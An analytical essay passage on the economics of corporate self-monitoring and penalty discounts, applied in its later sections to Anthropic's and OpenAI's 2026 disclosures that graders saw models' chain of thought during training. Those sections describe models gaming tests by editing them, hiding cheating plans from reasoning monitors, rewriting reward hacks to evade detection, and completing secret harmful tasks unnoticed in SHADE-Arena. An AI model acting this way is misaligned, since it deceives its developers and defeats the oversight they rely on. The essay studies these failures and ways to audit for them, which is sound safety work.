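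| The supervisor made thorough checks, but a forged report fooled him; police found the payment years later | May succeed | No discount, and a long cartel | Not liable if the board had a working reporting system |

The British defence can therefore succeed for a company that never found its bribe and fail for one that found it within weeks. This is more reasonable than it seems, because the offence is failing to prevent bribery. The Delaware rule has the opposite gap. It protects the directors in the first row despite the company's poor approval step, as long as they did not know how poor it was.

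That gap closes on 14 April if the accountant's finding reaches the board. If the finance director ignores her note and doesn't tell the board, the directors may still be safe, but he may be liable as an officer. The directors would be at greater risk if the company depended on public contracts and they had never set up any way to hear about bribery, as the Blue Bell directors allegedly never did for contamination.

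## How penalties for caught violations affect monitoring

The pump company learned of its bribe because an accountant asked to see a research report. If she had not asked, the authorities might never have heard of the payment, and the company would not have faced a fine. Its managers might conclude that she should ask fewer questions. Whether fewer questions would save the company money depends on how the law treats violations that a company finds itself. Economists and legal scholars have worked out fairly exactly when they would.

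### Why a company may prefer not to look

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that strict liability, the American rule that a company answers for its employees' crimes however good its controls, can discourage monitoring. If every violation carries the same fine, then

expected fines = violations × share punished × fine per violation

The share punished is the fraction of violations for which the authorities fine the company. It differs from the detection rate of the company's own review, because the authorities may not hear of everything the review finds.

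Monitoring reduces violations because employees who expect the company to catch them commit fewer. But it also gives the company evidence about the violations that still happen, and some of that evidence reaches the authorities.

Monitoring can increase a company's expected fines even when it prevents violations. Suppose that without monitoring, employees commit 10 violations a year and the authorities punish 10% of them, so the company can expect one fine a year. If employees commit 8 violations with monitoring and the authorities punish 50% of them, the company can expect four fines a year.

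Raising the fine in response to corporate crime would give the company a stronger reason not to monitor. At $100,000 per violation, the company expects to pay $100,000 a year without monitoring and $400,000 with it, a gap of $300,000. At $1 million per violation, it expects to pay $1 million without monitoring and $4 million with it, a gap of $3 million.

If a company commits 10 violations a year, each carrying a $100,000 fine, and monitoring raises the number caught from one to four, the fine must fall by 75% to keep the company's total fines from rising. If the monitoring costs $20,000 a year, the fine must fall by 80%, to $20,000, to offset that cost as well. Without any discount, monitoring would have to reduce the number of violations from 10 to 2 for the company to break even, assuming 40% are still caught.

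The discount needed depends heavily on how much monitoring reduces violations and how much it raises the chance of punishment. In an example from *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997), monitoring cuts violations from 5 to 3 and raises the chance of punishment from one in five to one in two. Expected fines rise from 1 to 1.5 times the fine for a single violation, so a one-third discount would cancel the increase.

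### How the company's findings reach the authorities

If the company could keep all its review's findings secret, the share punished would stay at 10%, and monitoring would reduce its expected fines from 1 to 0.8. The argument therefore depends on some risk that the findings will get out. Arlen and Kraakman give several reasons to expect one. Prosecutors who suspect a crime can demand the company's records, and an American company, unlike a person, cannot refuse on the ground that it would incriminate itself. Some laws pay rewards to employees who report wrongdoing, and others punish managers who fail to report it.

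Their main example is a securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls to catch fraud. The recordings deter some brokers from fraud, but they also give prosecutors evidence against the firm when other brokers commit it anyway. American investigators used the trading records and taped conversations of one firm, Princeton Newport, to build a case against it.

The argument is weakest for violations that hurt the company itself, since an employer whose staff steal from it will look for thieves whatever the fine. The pump company, however, gained a contract from the bribe. Arlen and Kraakman point out that when a company profits from violations, monitoring also costs it the profit from each one it deters.

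Hamdani and Klement reach a related conclusion about professional firms. They argue that harsh penalties on the whole firm might discourage monitoring, and that civil fines could deter misconduct better under some conditions. Many people assume that the threat of a collapse like that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its conviction gives such firms a powerful reason to contain misconduct.

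### Better approvals and better reviews

A fixed fine does not discourage every control. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less profitable, from policing measures, which raise the chance of punishment. The pump company's approval step is mainly a preventive measure, and its monthly review is mainly a policing measure.

If the company improves its approval step and blocks 2 of the 10 bribes, while the authorities still punish 10% of the rest, its expected fines fall from 1 to 0.8. Strict liability therefore lowers the company's costs when it improves its approvals, even though it raises them when the company improves its review. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that strict liability is usually the better way to encourage prevention, because the company knows more than a court does about which approvals, pay schemes and hiring checks would work.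 A court that tried to specify these measures would miss some and get others wrong, whereas under strict liability it only has to set the fine correctly.

Some measures both prevent violations and help detect them. If the supervisor starts demanding proof of work for every invoice, he will stop some bribes but also create a record of who approved the others. Arlen and Kraakman treat such a measure as partly policing, and the company has to weigh the same risk as it does with the review.

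For the approval step alone, there is a good case for treating every bribe as a failure and charging the same fine no matter who found it. But the company would then also pay that fine for bribes its own review found.

Even when monitoring reduces a company's fines, the company may save much less than everybody else gains. Arlen and Kraakman vary their example so that monitoring cuts violations from 5 to 2 and raises the chance of punishment from one in five to one in three. The expected number of fines drops from 1 to 2/3. Suppose each violation does $60,000 of harm and the law sets the fine at $180,000, so that the expected fine per violation equals the harm when the company monitors. Monitoring then saves the company $60,000 in expected fines but prevents $180,000 of harm. If monitoring costs $100,000, the company will not do it, even though the harm prevented exceeds the cost.

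The fine would have to be at least $300,000 to change the company's mind. But with a one-in-three chance of punishment, the company would expect to pay $100,000 for each violation that did $60,000 of harm. It would spend too much on prevention or give up useful business that carried some risk of misconduct, so no single fine gives the right incentive for both controls.

### A high fine with a discount for monitoring

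One solution is to fine only companies that failed to monitor properly. A company with a good review process would pay nothing for violations that happened anyway, so finding them would not raise its costs. Arlen and Kraakman see two drawbacks. The company would have less reason to improve the approval step because it would no longer bear the cost of the harm its business causes, and courts would have to know what proper monitoring is.

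They prefer to combine the two approaches, with a high fine for companies that do not monitor and report and a much lower one for those that do. The lower fine should equal the harm divided by the share of violations punished when the company monitors well. In the simplest version, the high fine should be at least the harm divided by the share punished when the company does not monitor well. With $60,000 of harm per violation and the numbers from the first example, the lower fine is $60,000 / 0.5 = $120,000 and the high fine is at least $60,000 / 0.1 = $600,000.

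| What the company does | Violations | Share punished | Fine for each | Expected fines | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not monitor | 10 | 10% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Monitors, but gets no discount | 8 | 50% | $600,000 | $2,400,000 | $480,000 |
| Monitors, reports and gets the discount | 8 | 50% | $120,000 | $480,000 | $480,000 |

With the discount, the company's expected fines equal the harm it causes, whether or not it monitors. Monitoring saves it $120,000, the harm of the two violations prevented, so it will pay for a review that costs less than that but not one that costs more. It still pays for each violation that gets past the approval step.

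The company must also be better off reporting a violation than hiding it. If it reports the violation, it pays $120,000. If it hides the violation and is caught, it pays $600,000. When the authorities have a 30% chance of finding out, hiding costs $180,000 on average, so reporting is cheaper. When the chance is only 10%, hiding costs $60,000 on average, and the penalty for hiding would have to exceed $1.2 million to make reporting cheaper.

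Deterrence also depends on whether employees believe the company will report them. A sales manager may doubt that it will report a bribe that won it a contract, and he may be right, because after the bribe the company has a reason to keep quiet. Arlen and Kraakman argue that strict liability does nothing to make the company's threat to report credible, but that a large penalty reduction for monitoring and reporting does, because employees can see that the company would lose money by covering for them.

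### Testing the American sentencing discounts

The same comparison shows when the sentencing guidelines give a company enough reason to report. A company with a $10 million base fine and no manager involved can cut its minimum fine from $10 million to $0.5 million by reporting promptly, cooperating and accepting responsibility. Counting only minimum fines, it gains by reporting if the authorities have more than a 5% chance of discovering the crime anyway. If the sales manager took part, the minimum fine drops from $14 million to $4 million, and the chance of discovery has to exceed about 29%.

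Large companies often start with even higher scores, because the guidelines add points for size when senior people are involved. Arlen and Kraakman calculated that for such a company the five-point reduction may only halve the fine. Reporting then makes financial sense only if the bribe has at least a 50% chance of being discovered anyway, and few bribes do.

They also objected that a company gets the largest discount only if it finds the crime before the government does, which can reward too much monitoring. Suppose a company monitors sensibly, the authorities punish half of all violations, and the company and the government are equally likely to find each of these first. The company could spend more and find three quarters of violations before the government finds any. If the extra spending deters nobody else, it is a waste for society, but it still reduces the company's expected fines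 whenever the penalty is more than twice as large when the government finds a violation first. The Justice Department's 2026 policy on self-disclosure creates a similar incentive to be first.

Declinations raise the opposite worry, which Arlen and Kraakman had about similar earlier policies. If a company that reports pays only for the damage in the cases that are discovered, it pays too little overall. In the example above, monitoring leads to punishment for 4 of 8 violations. A company that returns its profit from those four keeps its profit from the others, so it has less reason to repair the approval step than it would if it faced a full fine.

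### Why a discount for confessing need not weaken deterrence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that smaller fines for companies that confess need not encourage crime. In their model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act that benefits them. An agency examines a random share, p, of the population and fines each violator it finds an amount s. Someone who cares only about the average outcome commits the act if the benefit is at least the expected fine, p × s.

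The agency then offers a lower, certain fine, r, to anyone who confesses. People who committed the act confess if r is no more than p × s. If the agency sets r equal to p × s, the act costs the same on average as before, so the same people commit it, but they now confess and the agency does not have to spend money examining them.

Suppose a rule covers 1,000 factories, and 200 break it. The agency inspects 10% of them at a cost of $2,000 each and fines violators $100,000. It spends $200,000, catches about 20 violators and collects about $2 million. If it instead fines violators only $10,000 when they confess, all 200 confess and pay a total of $2 million. The agency then inspects 10% of the other 800 factories for $160,000. This saves $40,000 without changing the number of violations.

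Confession brings a second saving if the owners dislike risk. Paying a $10,000 fine for certain worries them less than a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000. The agency can therefore fine owners who confess slightly more than $10,000 without weakening deterrence, and nobody has to bear the risk.

The 90% discount in this example reflects the 10% chance that the agency would have caught the factory anyway, rather than rewarding good character. If the agency inspected 20% of factories, the right fine for a factory that confessed would be $20,000. If it stopped inspecting altogether, nobody would pay anything to confess. At the original 10% chance of being caught, a discount larger than 90% would make breaking the rule cheaper than before, and some owners whom a $10,000 cost had deterred would break it.

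Unlike the people in this model, the managers of a large company often do not know what violations have occurred and must first decide whether to look, which is the problem Arlen describes. A reduced fine for confessing, set in the same way, can help there too. Suppose the company in the first example reviews its payments, finds 4 of its 8 violations and reports them at a tenth of the full fine each. The other 4 each still have a 10% chance of a full fine. The company expects to pay 4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.8 of a full fine, compared with 1 if it never looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, state the general principle that the expected fine for a violation should stay roughly the same whether or not the company has audited itself.

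To apply this, an agency needs to know how likely it was to catch each violation without help, and it usually has only a rough idea. Legislators and regulators have instead written general rules, which they first had to do on a large scale in environmental law.

### Coors and the audit privilege laws

Pfaff and Sanchirico describe cases in which companies discovered that practices they had thought harmless were releasing more pollution than the law allowed. The companies told the regulators, who might never have found out otherwise, and the regulators fined them heavily. Coors, the brewing company, became the best-known example in Colorado. Industry lawyers responded by asking for protection.

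Several states responded with an audit privilege, which lets a company keep its environmental audit documents out of court and away from its opponents. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993, and Colorado combined a privilege with immunity from penalties the following year. By August 2001 the federal Environmental Protection Agency listed 26 states with a privilege, immunity or both. To qualify, a company normally had to report what it found and fix the problem promptly.

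In Arlen's formula, a privilege keeps the share of violations punished from rising when the company monitors. Monitoring reduces the number of violations from 10 to 8 while the share stays at 10%, so expected fines fall to 0.8. Arlen and Kraakman accept that a privilege removes the penalty for auditing, but they think it is a poor way to do so. The authorities cannot use the audit against the employees who broke the law, so those employees are less likely to be punished than if the company could hand over its evidence. The government must also spend money rediscovering facts that the company already knows.

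Another disadvantage of a privilege is that fines must be very large because only a small share of violations is punished. If a violation causes $60,000 of harm and 10% of violations are punished, the right fine is $600,000, which might bankrupt a small company. Under the combined scheme, a company that monitored and reported would pay $120,000. A privilege also covers only audits, so companies may spend money on audits when a different control would catch more violations.

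The EPA took a similar view. It called the state laws "secrecy and amnesty" policies and threatened to revoke the authority to enforce federal environmental rules from states that passed them. It offered companies lower penalties instead.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

The EPA's Audit Policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, reduces only the "gravity" part of a fine, which is the punishment added on top of the "economic benefit." The economic benefit is what the company gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by putting off new equipment.

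Suppose a factory stores a chemical without telling the local authorities, and the fine would normally be $100,000, made up of $20,000 in economic benefit and $80,000 for gravity. On 1 June the factory discovers the omission. To get the full discount, it must meet these conditions:

- It found the violation through a systematic programme of auditing.
- It tells the EPA within 21 days, by 22 June, and does so before the government or somebody suing the company has prompted it.
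- It corrects the violation within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another.
- It cooperates with the EPA throughout.
- The violation is not part of a repeated pattern, and it has not caused serious harm and is not likely to.

If the factory meets all of the conditions, it pays only the $20,000. If it found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions, the EPA takes 75% off the gravity part, and the factory pays $40,000. If it waits until August to tell anyone, it can expect to pay the whole $100,000.

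The $20,000 difference between the first two outcomes depends on how the company discovered the violation, which does not matter for a declination. The EPA gives a larger discount for violations found through a systematic programme than for those found by chance. But both discounts are large, so a company without such a programme still has a strong reason to report violations it finds. The policy encourages systematic auditing less than its full discount suggests, since companies can get most of that discount without auditing systematically.

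The reduction is also uncertain because the policy guides the EPA's staff, and companies cannot enforce it in court. Industry critics complained that it left the risk of criminal prosecution unclear.

### What companies chose to report

The EPA cited the number of companies using the policy as evidence that it worked. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined what those companies disclosed.

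One study used EPA records from 1994 to 1999 to compare 137 cases under the Audit Policy, which contained about 3,400 violations, with the agency's ordinary enforcement cases. The ordinary cases included about 19,700 violations that the EPA handled in its own tribunals and about 1,600 that went to court. The study matched each Audit Policy case to the closest type on the EPA's own list of violation types.

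| | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in the EPA's tribunals; $527,236 in court |

The telephone company GTE added 600 violations at 314 facilities to the totals. In 511 cases it had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, and in the other 89 it had no plan for diesel spills. These were real breaches, and firefighters have good reason to want to know where the acid is, but the violations were far less serious than one would expect from a total of 600.

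A few huge cases like this one could have distorted the comparison, so Pfaff and Sanchirico repeated it using only the first violation in each record. Reporting failures still made up more than 70% of the Audit Policy cases. The comparison of fines is rougher because about half the ordinary records did not list a fine. Among violations of the same law, however, fines were also generally lower for the self-reported ones.

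The comparison does not show what share of all violations involved paperwork. EPA inspectors tend to look for the violations that matter most to them, so ordinary cases may include too few reporting failures, and the Audit Policy cases include too many. The records also leave out companies that audited themselves, corrected a leak and told nobody. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that these unreported corrections may count as a regulatory success, although the policy gives those companies nothing.

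Their most convincing explanation is based on how the discount is structured. Let x be the gravity part's share of the total fine and p the chance that the EPA would find the violation on its own. A company that reports the violation pays a fraction 1 − x of the fine, while one that stays silent expects to pay a fraction p. Reporting is therefore cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p.

GTE's economic benefit from not reporting the batteries was $52,264, and the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million, about 98% of the total. It gained by reporting even if the EPA had only about a 2% chance of discovering the omission. If a factory saved so much by not replacing its filters that the economic benefit is half of its fine, it gains by reporting only if the EPA has more than a 50% chance of catching it. Raising the fine would not persuade this factory to report if the economic benefit remained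 half of the total.

The risk of private lawsuits is another possible explanation. In the United States, citizens can sue some polluters, and they generally have a better claim over an illegal discharge than over a form that the company has since filed. Reporting failures may also be cheaper to find than leaks. Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test these explanations against one another because they knew how the fine was split between its two parts in only a few cases. In GTE's case and five of the seven others, the economic benefit was about 2% of the total fine or less.

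### Whether companies that disclose go on to behave better

A company that reports minor violations may still have good controls. If so, the EPA can learn about those controls from the report and inspect the company less often.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared facilities that disclosed violations to the EPA and committed to self-policing with facilities that had not disclosed. On average, the facilities that disclosed went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators reduced their scrutiny of them.

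Both effects appeared among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of either among those with a history of violations. Short writes that disclosure can distinguish "great" facilities from merely "good" ones but cannot show that a bad one has become good. She adds that regulators closely watched the bad facilities, so they did not seem fooled by the disclosures.

In the version published in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Toffel and Short (2011) report that, on average, regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that disclosed violations, and those companies improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. They conclude that the lighter enforcement was warranted.

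Pollution events are a better measure here than recorded violations. If regulators inspect a facility less often, they will record fewer violations even if nothing has improved. Edmondson encountered the same counting problem in the hospital units she studied. Accidental releases are harder to overlook, though somebody still has to report them.

The study cannot easily show that disclosure caused the improvement, because managers who were already planning to spend more on pollution control may have been more willing to disclose violations. This hardly matters to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, since a facility that discloses is still likely to do better. It matters more to a legislator who hopes that discounts will reform bad companies, because the 2008 results do not support that hope for facilities with poor records.

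### Credit for programmes that exist on paper

A discount on fines gives companies a reason to do whatever earns it, which may be easier than finding serious violations. Suppose a court takes 60% off the fine of any company with a monitoring programme but cannot tell a good programme from a poor one. The company in the first example could buy a manual and an annual training video that change nothing. It would still have 10 violations and a 10% chance of punishment, but its expected fines would drop from 1 to 0.4.

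If the company set up a real review instead, employees would commit 8 violations and the authorities would punish half of them at the reduced rate, for an expected penalty of 8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6. The discount has made the useless programme the best choice, and the real one still costs more than having no programme.

Arlen and Kraakman recognise that their scheme depends on courts being able to judge monitoring, and that a court can check equipment such as video cameras and tape recorders fairly easily but has much more trouble judging human effort, such as whether anyone listened to the tapes. They still think a badly specified duty to monitor is better than strict liability, because it will lead to some monitoring where strict liability may lead to none. This argument is weaker when the duty leads only to a training video.

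A court can avoid the problem by giving credit only for violations that the company reports. The company with the manual then reports nothing and gets no discount, so it expects one full fine. If the company with the real review gets 80% off the fine for each violation it reports, and reports all 4 that the authorities would punish, it expects to pay 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 of a full fine. Arlen and Kraakman see the same advantage in schemes that require a report, since a company cannot earn the full discount by monitoring and then pretending that it found nothing.

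Giving companies credit for reporting violations encourages them to report the ones that do them little harm to admit. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that companies reported mostly minor violations. They raise the possibility that some companies did this to distract the EPA from major violations, or to make inspectors think well of them. But they had no direct evidence of this, and the EPA did not officially adjust its inspections in return for reports.

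Minor reports may still be useful. An agency that receives 600 self-reports of battery violations does not have to look for those violations itself and can spend the time on leaks. But it also has to process the reports, which leaves less time for serious violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico leave open which effect is larger, because that depends on the agency's budget and on how its staff spend their time.

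The EPA's rules guard against some abuse by denying credit for repeated violations and requiring companies to correct the violations they report. They do not require a company to show what share of its violations it finds. An agency could ask for that evidence, such as results from tests with planted violations or from rechecks of a random sample. A company with only a manual would have no results to show, and one that had reported 600 batteries would still have to explain how often its audits found a leak.

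## Violations AI developers found in their own training

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported breaking a rule they had set for themselves. Each had accidentally let the systems that score its models during training read the reasoning the models write before answering. Neither company was offered a penalty discount like the EPA's for reporting the violation.

### Why developers hide the reasoning from the grader

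Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers call this text the chain of thought (CoT) and search it for signs of misbehaviour. For example, a model asked to fix a program until it passes a set of tests may write that the bug is too hard and that it will change the tests instead. The program would then pass, but a developer who read the chain of thought would know that the model had cheated.

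The difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt (called an episode), and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The grader can be a short piece of code or another AI model. In CoT grading, the grader can see the model's chain of thought, and it will probably give a low score if it reads a plan to change the tests. Training can then reinforce either not cheating or cheating without writing about it. In the second case, developers detect fewer cheats because their detection rate has fallen, and they may wrongly conclude that the model has improved.

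*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes an experiment in which training made a monitor useless. The researchers trained a small language model on simple equations and rewarded it whenever a monitor rejected its chain of thought. The model learned to produce reasoning that the monitor rejected every time. When the researchers added a second reward meant to keep the reasoning informative, the model still learned to fool the monitor. Tying the reward directly to the monitor's verdict creates much stronger pressure than a grader that happens to see the reasoning, so the experiment cannot show how much harm accidental exposure does.

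Developers also use a model's chain of thought to investigate incidents. After one of its models attacked outside systems, Anthropic cited the model's reasoning as evidence of what the model had believed about its surroundings.

### Two errors at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its published account of the model's abilities and safety tests. The company clarified there that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

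Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported a lapse in which a technical error had let the chain of thought influence the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Most of these episodes came late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 8% of episodes were exposed. These were all in three areas: operating software through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

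Opus 4.6 therefore had both errors. In February, Anthropic described how it had trained the model's reasoning but mentioned only the smaller error. It had apparently found a leak that affected fewer than one episode in 10,000 while missing another that affected about one in 12.

Anthropic said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient" for more capable models.

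### Redwood's argument about the process

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, judged the company more harshly in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which lists three incidents. Besides the two errors, graders had seen the chain of thought of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. Redwood argues that after noticing the smaller error, Anthropic should have changed its process enough to rule out another exposure.

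Redwood is less concerned about current models than about later ones. It expects developers to hand more of their work to AI systems, and people to have less time to check for mistakes. A developer that cannot be sure it trained a model as planned may draw the wrong conclusions from its safety tests. Any test, including one that examines the chain of thought, loses its value if the developer accidentally trains on it.

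The three incidents are not equally good evidence for this. The Opus 4 case seems to have been a failure to set a clear rule rather than a failure to follow one. The two later errors overlapped in Opus 4.6, so the larger one did not begin after a warning. The stronger complaint is that Anthropic found the small error but missed the large one in the same model before publishing the system card. The pump company would be in a similar position if it had found one bribe and never checked its other payments to foreign consultants.

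Redwood also thanked Anthropic for its openness and encouraged it to continue. Outsiders cannot inspect a developer's graders, so they would probably not have learned of the errors if the company had not disclosed them. There is almost none of the outside evidence that was most useful to the regulator in the earlier example. If critics treated each disclosure only as an admission of failure, they would discourage the disclosures they mainly rely on for information.

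Redwood does not take the errors as typical of how carefully Anthropic carries out its safety work. It says Anthropic's case that its models are safe does not depend much on reading their reasoning, so protecting the chain of thought was not a top priority, and it thinks the company tries harder on more central measures. Anthropic's risk report is broadly consistent with this. In it, Anthropic argues that a model trying to copy itself to an outside server would probably reveal the plan in its reasoning, but rates the monitoring that would catch this as only a weak protection.

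The caveat also narrows the claim in Redwood's title. The errors show that the process for keeping the chain of thought away from graders was inadequate. They are weaker evidence about other processes, unless the same teams and checks also protect things that matter more to Anthropic.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered Redwood's post publicly, though it had already conceded in its risk report that its standards would have to rise. According to comments under a copy of the post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error also affected Claude Opus 4.7, in 7.8% of episodes, and Opus 4.8 to a much smaller extent. If Anthropic had trained most of Opus 4.7 before it found the error, that model adds little to the case against the company. The drop in Opus 4.8 suggests that Anthropic had begun to fix the problem.

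### What an audit of 100 episodes would have found

Redwood Research suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that several groups may have built training tasks in parallel, each able to make the same mistake, with nobody responsible for checking them all. It estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of one person's time and that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken about two weeks of work.

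One of its suggestions is simple. An inspector picks 100 random episodes and reads exactly what the grader received in each. If a share s of all episodes exposes the chain of thought, the chance that at least one of n random episodes does so is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A random sample of 100 episodes has a 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%, chance of including at least one affected by the 8% error. For an error in 0.01% of episodes, the chance is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. The smaller error affected less than 0.01% of episodes, so the chance of sampling it was even lower.

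| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Anthropic had thus found one error that this audit would almost certainly have missed. It had not yet found the other, which the audit would almost certainly have caught. Even if an audit of 100 episodes had found no errors, an error could still have affected up to 3% of all episodes.

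As Redwood points out, the audit works only if the inspector knows what to look for. Someone checking whether the grader scored the answers correctly might overlook the chain of thought. If she noticed the exposure in only one of every ten affected episodes, the chance of catching the 8% error in a sample of 100 episodes would fall to 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. She might not notice it at all if nobody had told her that the grader should not see the reasoning. A developer may also have no representative sample to inspect before it has trained a model on a new set of tasks, so the audit might have come too late for Opus 4.6 but in time for Mythos Preview.

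Detecting the smaller error requires a different method. Redwood suggests focusing some audits on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. But even if all the exposed episodes had been in the last tenth of training, the rate there would be at most 0.1%, and a sample of 100 episodes from that part would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Checking at least one episode of every kind of task would help more if the fault were in the task itself, because it would cover rare tasks as well as common ones.

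A computer can check far more episodes than a person can read. Redwood proposes taking finished episodes, changing only the chain of thought, and having the grader score them again. If the score changes, the grader must have seen the reasoning. Some graders give slightly different scores to identical inputs, so the test would miss effects smaller than that variation. It would also miss episodes where the grader received the reasoning but the score didn't change, so a developer would do well to check the grader's input directly too.

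Anthropic had already tested another of its controls by planting violations. It monitors training episodes for reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as changing the tests. Anthropic ran an important component of this monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks, and the component flagged about 90% of them often enough that the company would have rated them a severe issue. It did not reliably catch some others, including doing only the graded part of a task and stating a wrong answer confidently enough to convince the grader.

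Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitoring reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, detection fell by between 1% and 60%, but never below the level for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor. That defence is reasonable only if Anthropic can verify the claim, and in December 2025 it could have made the same claim about the chain of thought.

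### Whether the exposure changed the models

Anthropic does not know whether the larger error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

One commenter on Redwood's post doubted that there was any effect, arguing that in office work or computer use the grader checks whether the model finished the task, so the reasoning should not change the score. Others replied that a grading model might mark down an openly stated intention to cheat even if it was instructed to judge only the result. The risk report gives this reply some support, because it says the graders that saw the reasoning included preference models in some cases. A preference model predicts which response its trainers would prefer, so it has more room to react to the reasoning than a program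 that checks whether a file exists.

In a test called SHADE-Arena, the model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful secret one without alerting a weaker model that monitors it. Anthropic reported in February that Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. It suggested two possible causes of the drop. It had trained the newer models partly on reasoning written by older ones, and the models sometimes wrote reasoning in their visible answers, which graders are supposed to see. The larger error is a third possible cause, which Anthropic apparently had not yet found. Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in too many ways for the drop to show which cause mattered.

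In the same test, Mythos Preview also completed the secret task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable increase in the model's control over what it writes, and still has moderate confidence in its monitoring.

Anthropic has also tested whether the reasoning contains a hidden code. For Opus 4.6, it trained one version of the model on original chains of thought and another on paraphrases, which would have removed most codes. The two did about equally well on mathematics problems, and a similar test of Mythos Preview gave a similar result. This is good evidence against a code, but the test is little help in detecting the harm that CoT grading is most likely to cause. If a model stops mentioning that it plans to cheat, a paraphrase will omit the plan too.

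Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. Like Anthropic, he suspects that the training changes the reasoning indirectly, through the visible answers, and he does not think the accidental exposures are the main reason. If he is right, a developer could keep every grader from seeing the chain of thought and still produce models whose reasoning is hard to trust.

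### OpenAI's scan of its past training

In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. Its reasons were that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave, and that it had heard some people at OpenAI worked hard to keep training from affecting the chain of thought.

OpenAI later found that it had made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's account of the problem, graders had seen the chain of thought (CoT) in some of the training for recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI discovered this after it built a system to detect CoT grading automatically and ran it on past training runs.

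Redwood's praise had therefore depended on an absence of detections. Neither of its reasons involved checking what OpenAI's graders had received. A model that openly describes its bad intentions is some evidence that training has not suppressed such statements, but it does not rule out exposure in a small share of episodes or in a later model. A company that detects almost none of its exposed graders can report having none, however many there are. Anthropic, which had found and published its errors, looked worse than OpenAI, which had not yet published any. Redwood did qualify its praise with "seemingly", but anyone ranking the two companies on their public records in April 2026 would have made the same mistake as a hospital director who rewards the unit that reports the fewest errors.

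The scan is a working detective control, and OpenAI deserves credit for running it on old training runs as well as new ones, since the old runs were likely to produce embarrassing findings about models it had already released. But those findings also show a gap in its earlier safeguards. The exposed grader had passed whatever checks were in place at the time, and OpenAI learned of it too late to train the affected models differently.

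Redwood hopes the system will prevent the problem from recurring and thinks it may be a reliable solution at OpenAI. The discovery alone cannot establish this, because it does not show what share of exposed graders the scan finds. OpenAI could estimate that share by planting a few exposed graders or rechecking a random sample of the runs the scan has cleared. If the 1.5% applied to all of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, an audit of 100 random episodes would have had about a 78% chance of catching the error without the scan.

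### How far outsiders can trust the all-clear

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people can monitor its models. Redwood mostly agrees, saying that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about the risk of releasing the affected models.

The evidence came from two comparisons. A grader that saw the chain of thought gave similar scores to graders that did not, and a measure of how easily monitors can use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained a second affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the measure unaffected, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

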